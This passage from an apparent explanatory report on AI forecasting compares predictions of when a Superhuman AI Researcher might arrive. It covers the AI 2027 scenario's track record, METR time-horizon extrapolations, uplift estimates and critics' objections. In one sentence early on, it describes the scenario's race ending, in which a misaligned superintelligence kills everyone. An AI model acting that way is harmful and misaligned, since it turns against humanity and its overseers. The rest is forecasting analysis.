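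| Forecast by | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
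| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI that can do tasks that take a person weeks | Possible in 2027 if the trend holds |
| FutureSearch, October 2026 | Google DeepMind reports that a model has crossed an alert threshold for automated research | About 31% by the end of 2027 |

The last of these depends partly on what Google decides to report. People can also disagree about whether something has already happened, depending on how they define it. FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI's research intern met a stricter definition that requires the system to be "autonomous".

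### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast for 2027, is a story about a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, that automates all its coding and then builds superintelligence, both within that year. It has two endings, a negotiated slowdown and a race in which a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone.

The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the most likely single year for the events in their scenario, but thought it more likely than not that they would come later. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave an intelligence explosion an even chance, had moved to 2028 while they were writing. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning there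 was about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. An uneventful 2027 would therefore not refute the forecast, and the scenario's intermediate steps are a better test.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, and the leap would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. They expected slower growth in training compute and staff to cause further delay, before accounting for any help from AI.

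The measures behind these averages differ widely. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that uplift, by the forecasters' own estimate, was only 17% of what they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. Uplift is the most important of these measures for automated research, and it has since changed the most. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the story. Agents improved a great deal in those nine months, but the two estimates rest on different evidence, so part of the change may come from how uplift was measured.

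According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review checked the scenario in December and found its predictions largely correct on AI companies' revenue, power use, data-centre spending, coding and hacking, but badly wrong on society, the economy and regulation. Until a few weeks earlier, Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66 testable claims from the scenario, had put real progress at about 70% of the projections. Kokotajlo said the scenario "feels roughly on track".

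The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected agents to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the date earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had done so well on METR's tasks.

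Kokotajlo's group hardly changed its dates in August, when Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027, after METR's report contradicted the assumption about early speed-ups that had led them to push their dates back the previous December. The group deserves credit for revising its forecasts in public, but the dates need wide error bars because changing one input can move them by years.

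### How the November forecast works

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
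| Davidson's simple model, if software progress can sustain itself without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, because most of them start from METR's estimate of the acceleration or from what Anthropic and its staff have reported. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of the dates would move later.

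The February 2027 date needs the most caution. So much acceleration by November was very unlikely in the full model, so keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate discards at least 96% of them. Those that remain have unusually fast progress. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with agents' poor results in the shadow evaluations. When the group also required the simulated futures to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

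Extending Anthropic's automation figures has a different weakness, which is that the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, who concluded from these figures that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of the year. Anthropic's index was about 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through these points reaches 51% in February 2027 and 93% in December. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which economists often use to model the spread of a technology, already reaches 90% in February. Claude's share could also level off if the remaining tasks are much harder. Even at 93%, people would still be supervising the work.

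### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's time horizons offer a simpler way to look ahead. December 2027 is 21 months after March 2026, when Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, so if the horizon doubles every *d* months, it will then be

16 × 2^(21 ÷ d) hours

A doubling every four months gives 5.25 doublings and a result of about 610 hours, or 15 working weeks of 40 hours. A doubling every seven months gives three doublings and a result of about 130 hours, or three working weeks.

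METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original collection, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. At the faster pace, a time horizon of 16 hours in March would have grown to 64 hours by November and 76 by December. According to Clark, Cotra thought in the spring that about 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. The table uses her figure as a second starting point.

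| Doubling time | From 16 hours in March 2026 | From 100 hours in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 610 hours (15 weeks) | 800 hours (20 weeks) |
| 4.4 months | 440 hours (11 weeks) | 660 hours (17 weeks) |
| 7 months | 130 hours (3 weeks) | 330 hours (8 weeks) |

Every result is at least three weeks, so Anthropic's expectation of tasks that take weeks is cautious by this measure. It would come true even if progress slowed to its earlier pace.

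The middle row uses the 135-day doubling time estimated for 2025 in Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. The doubling time affects the result more than the starting point does. If METR's 16 hours were twice the true figure, the faster trend would reach each task length four months later. A doubling time of seven months instead of four would cut the December 2027 figure by almost four-fifths.

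Such a projection also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is about as hard as the last. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the increase from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to o1 (40 minutes) fell in the 2-to-30-minute range.

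That makes the earlier progress less impressive, but not the progress since 2025, when models could already do tasks longer than 30 minutes. Outside the easy range, Fithian found a nearly regular relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. It is unknown whether this relationship continues for tasks of several hundred hours.

### Why 600 hours would not make a researcher

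An agent with a 600-hour horizon would still fail half the time at tasks of that length. If its success rate followed the same curve as in the earlier example, its horizon at 80% success would be about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. A failure after weeks of work may also use up a lot of computing time before anyone notices.

Even full automation of coding may require a much longer time horizon. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder was an 80% time horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours), down from three years, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. From 150 hours in December 2027, with a doubling every four months, agents would get there in early 2029. They would get there sooner only if the doubling time kept shrinking or the requirement were lower. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted this method. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026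 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and they now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

The larger difficulty is that a time horizon describes a task's length but not the kind of work it involves. METR's November tests included some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which is part of METR's own research, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can improve at longer and longer programming tasks without learning to do this kind of work.

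Agents also do much worse in companies' daily work. Naam compares a reconstructed frontier time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, at 80% success, with the internal figures OpenAI and Google report. The reconstructed horizon is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the horizons inside the companies are about 12 and 9 minutes. Yet OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October. Both results can be true only if agents sometimes finish long tasks but also fail fairly often at short ones.

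If OpenAI's 12 minutes in October 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach about two and a quarter hours by December 2027, compared with the 150 hours projected from METR's tasks. The smaller figure probably understates the agents' ability, because researchers delegate some tasks that are vague or impossible, and human experts would fail at some of those too. But it is the better guide to what work a researcher could leave an agent to do unattended.

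### The assumptions behind earlier and later dates

Forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 have to assume that agents already cause most of the acceleration at Anthropic. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. If compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, then under a model by Greenblatt, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

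Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. That is a good reason to credit agents with less of the direct effect. Agents would still contribute indirectly if their usefulness persuaded Anthropic to move chips into experiments. But a company can't keep moving chips from other uses indefinitely, which is important for the 2027 forecast.

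Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing frontier AI. This follows if output grows with the square root of headcount, because a team cut by 98% would then produce about a seventh as much. OpenAI's median respondent would give up only 40% of the team's people, or 30% of its compute, to keep AI, which by similar reasoning implies that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast.

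The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI's staff were choosing between frontier AI and GPT-5.2, so any uplift calculated from their answers leaves out what GPT-5.2 already contributed. But GPT-5.2 dates from the end of METR's comparison period or just after it, so the survey is still evidence of how much newer models have added since. A gain of 1.3 times is far too small to explain a doubling of the pace, though Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

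Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have caught up on benchmarks even though its figures for automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He argues that Google should have fallen further behind if better internal agents determined who made the fastest progress. This is weaker than his other evidence, because Google's own chips and very large research staff could make up for weaker agents, and its rivals' best internal models may still be well ahead.

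Forecasts also differ on research judgement. In one extrapolation, it improves steadily along with other abilities, as Anthropic also suggests it may. METR's new tests and the failed papers on open questions support later dates, because agents have improved much less visibly at this work. These results don't show that progress has stopped, since none of the tests has a long record of scores.

Lifland and colleagues also assume that the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI will be quick, which is why they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. Tadepalli replies that METR's report contains no evidence about this step. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from hospitals, factories or law courts before it could surpass the experts there. This is a serious objection to the TED-AI forecast, but it does not affect the forecast for automated AI research.

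Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher has a little less than an even chance of arriving in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, if nobody slows development. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. So some people who reject 2027 as the most likely date differ from Lifland's group by only a year or a few years.

### Who has been right so far

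Forecasters who extended trends have done better recently than those who expected the trends to break. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd counts his own March 2025 forecasts among the underestimates.

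*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such error. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, with ten months of the year left. Sceptics also underestimated progress. In 2025, Ege Erdil, who co-founded a start-up to automate software engineering, said that AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software tasks autonomously, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Coding agents were doing such tasks routinely within a year. Erdil's other argument, that automated researchers would run short of computing power, has held up much better, since economists still disagree about it.

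FutureSearch (2025) is harder to score. It helped with the timelines forecast for *AI 2027* but predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-forecasters expected. Nobody has yet built an Automated Coder, so that prediction could still prove right.

This record supports the faster forecasts for 2027, but mainly for measurable abilities. Predicting a benchmark score is easier than predicting when a company could do without its researchers, and no forecaster has a record on the second kind of prediction. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the same forecasters have been much less successful at predicting politics, the economy and culture, which increasingly determine how AI develops. The mixed results of *AI 2027* fit this pattern.

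Political decisions could also change the dates, because Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel of professional forecasters from the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that a deliberate slowdown delays TED-AI by a year or more. Oscar calculates that allowing for all such delays makes the group's median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow. In practice, governments would have more reason to intervene if progress were rapid in 2027, but they would also have less time to agree on how.
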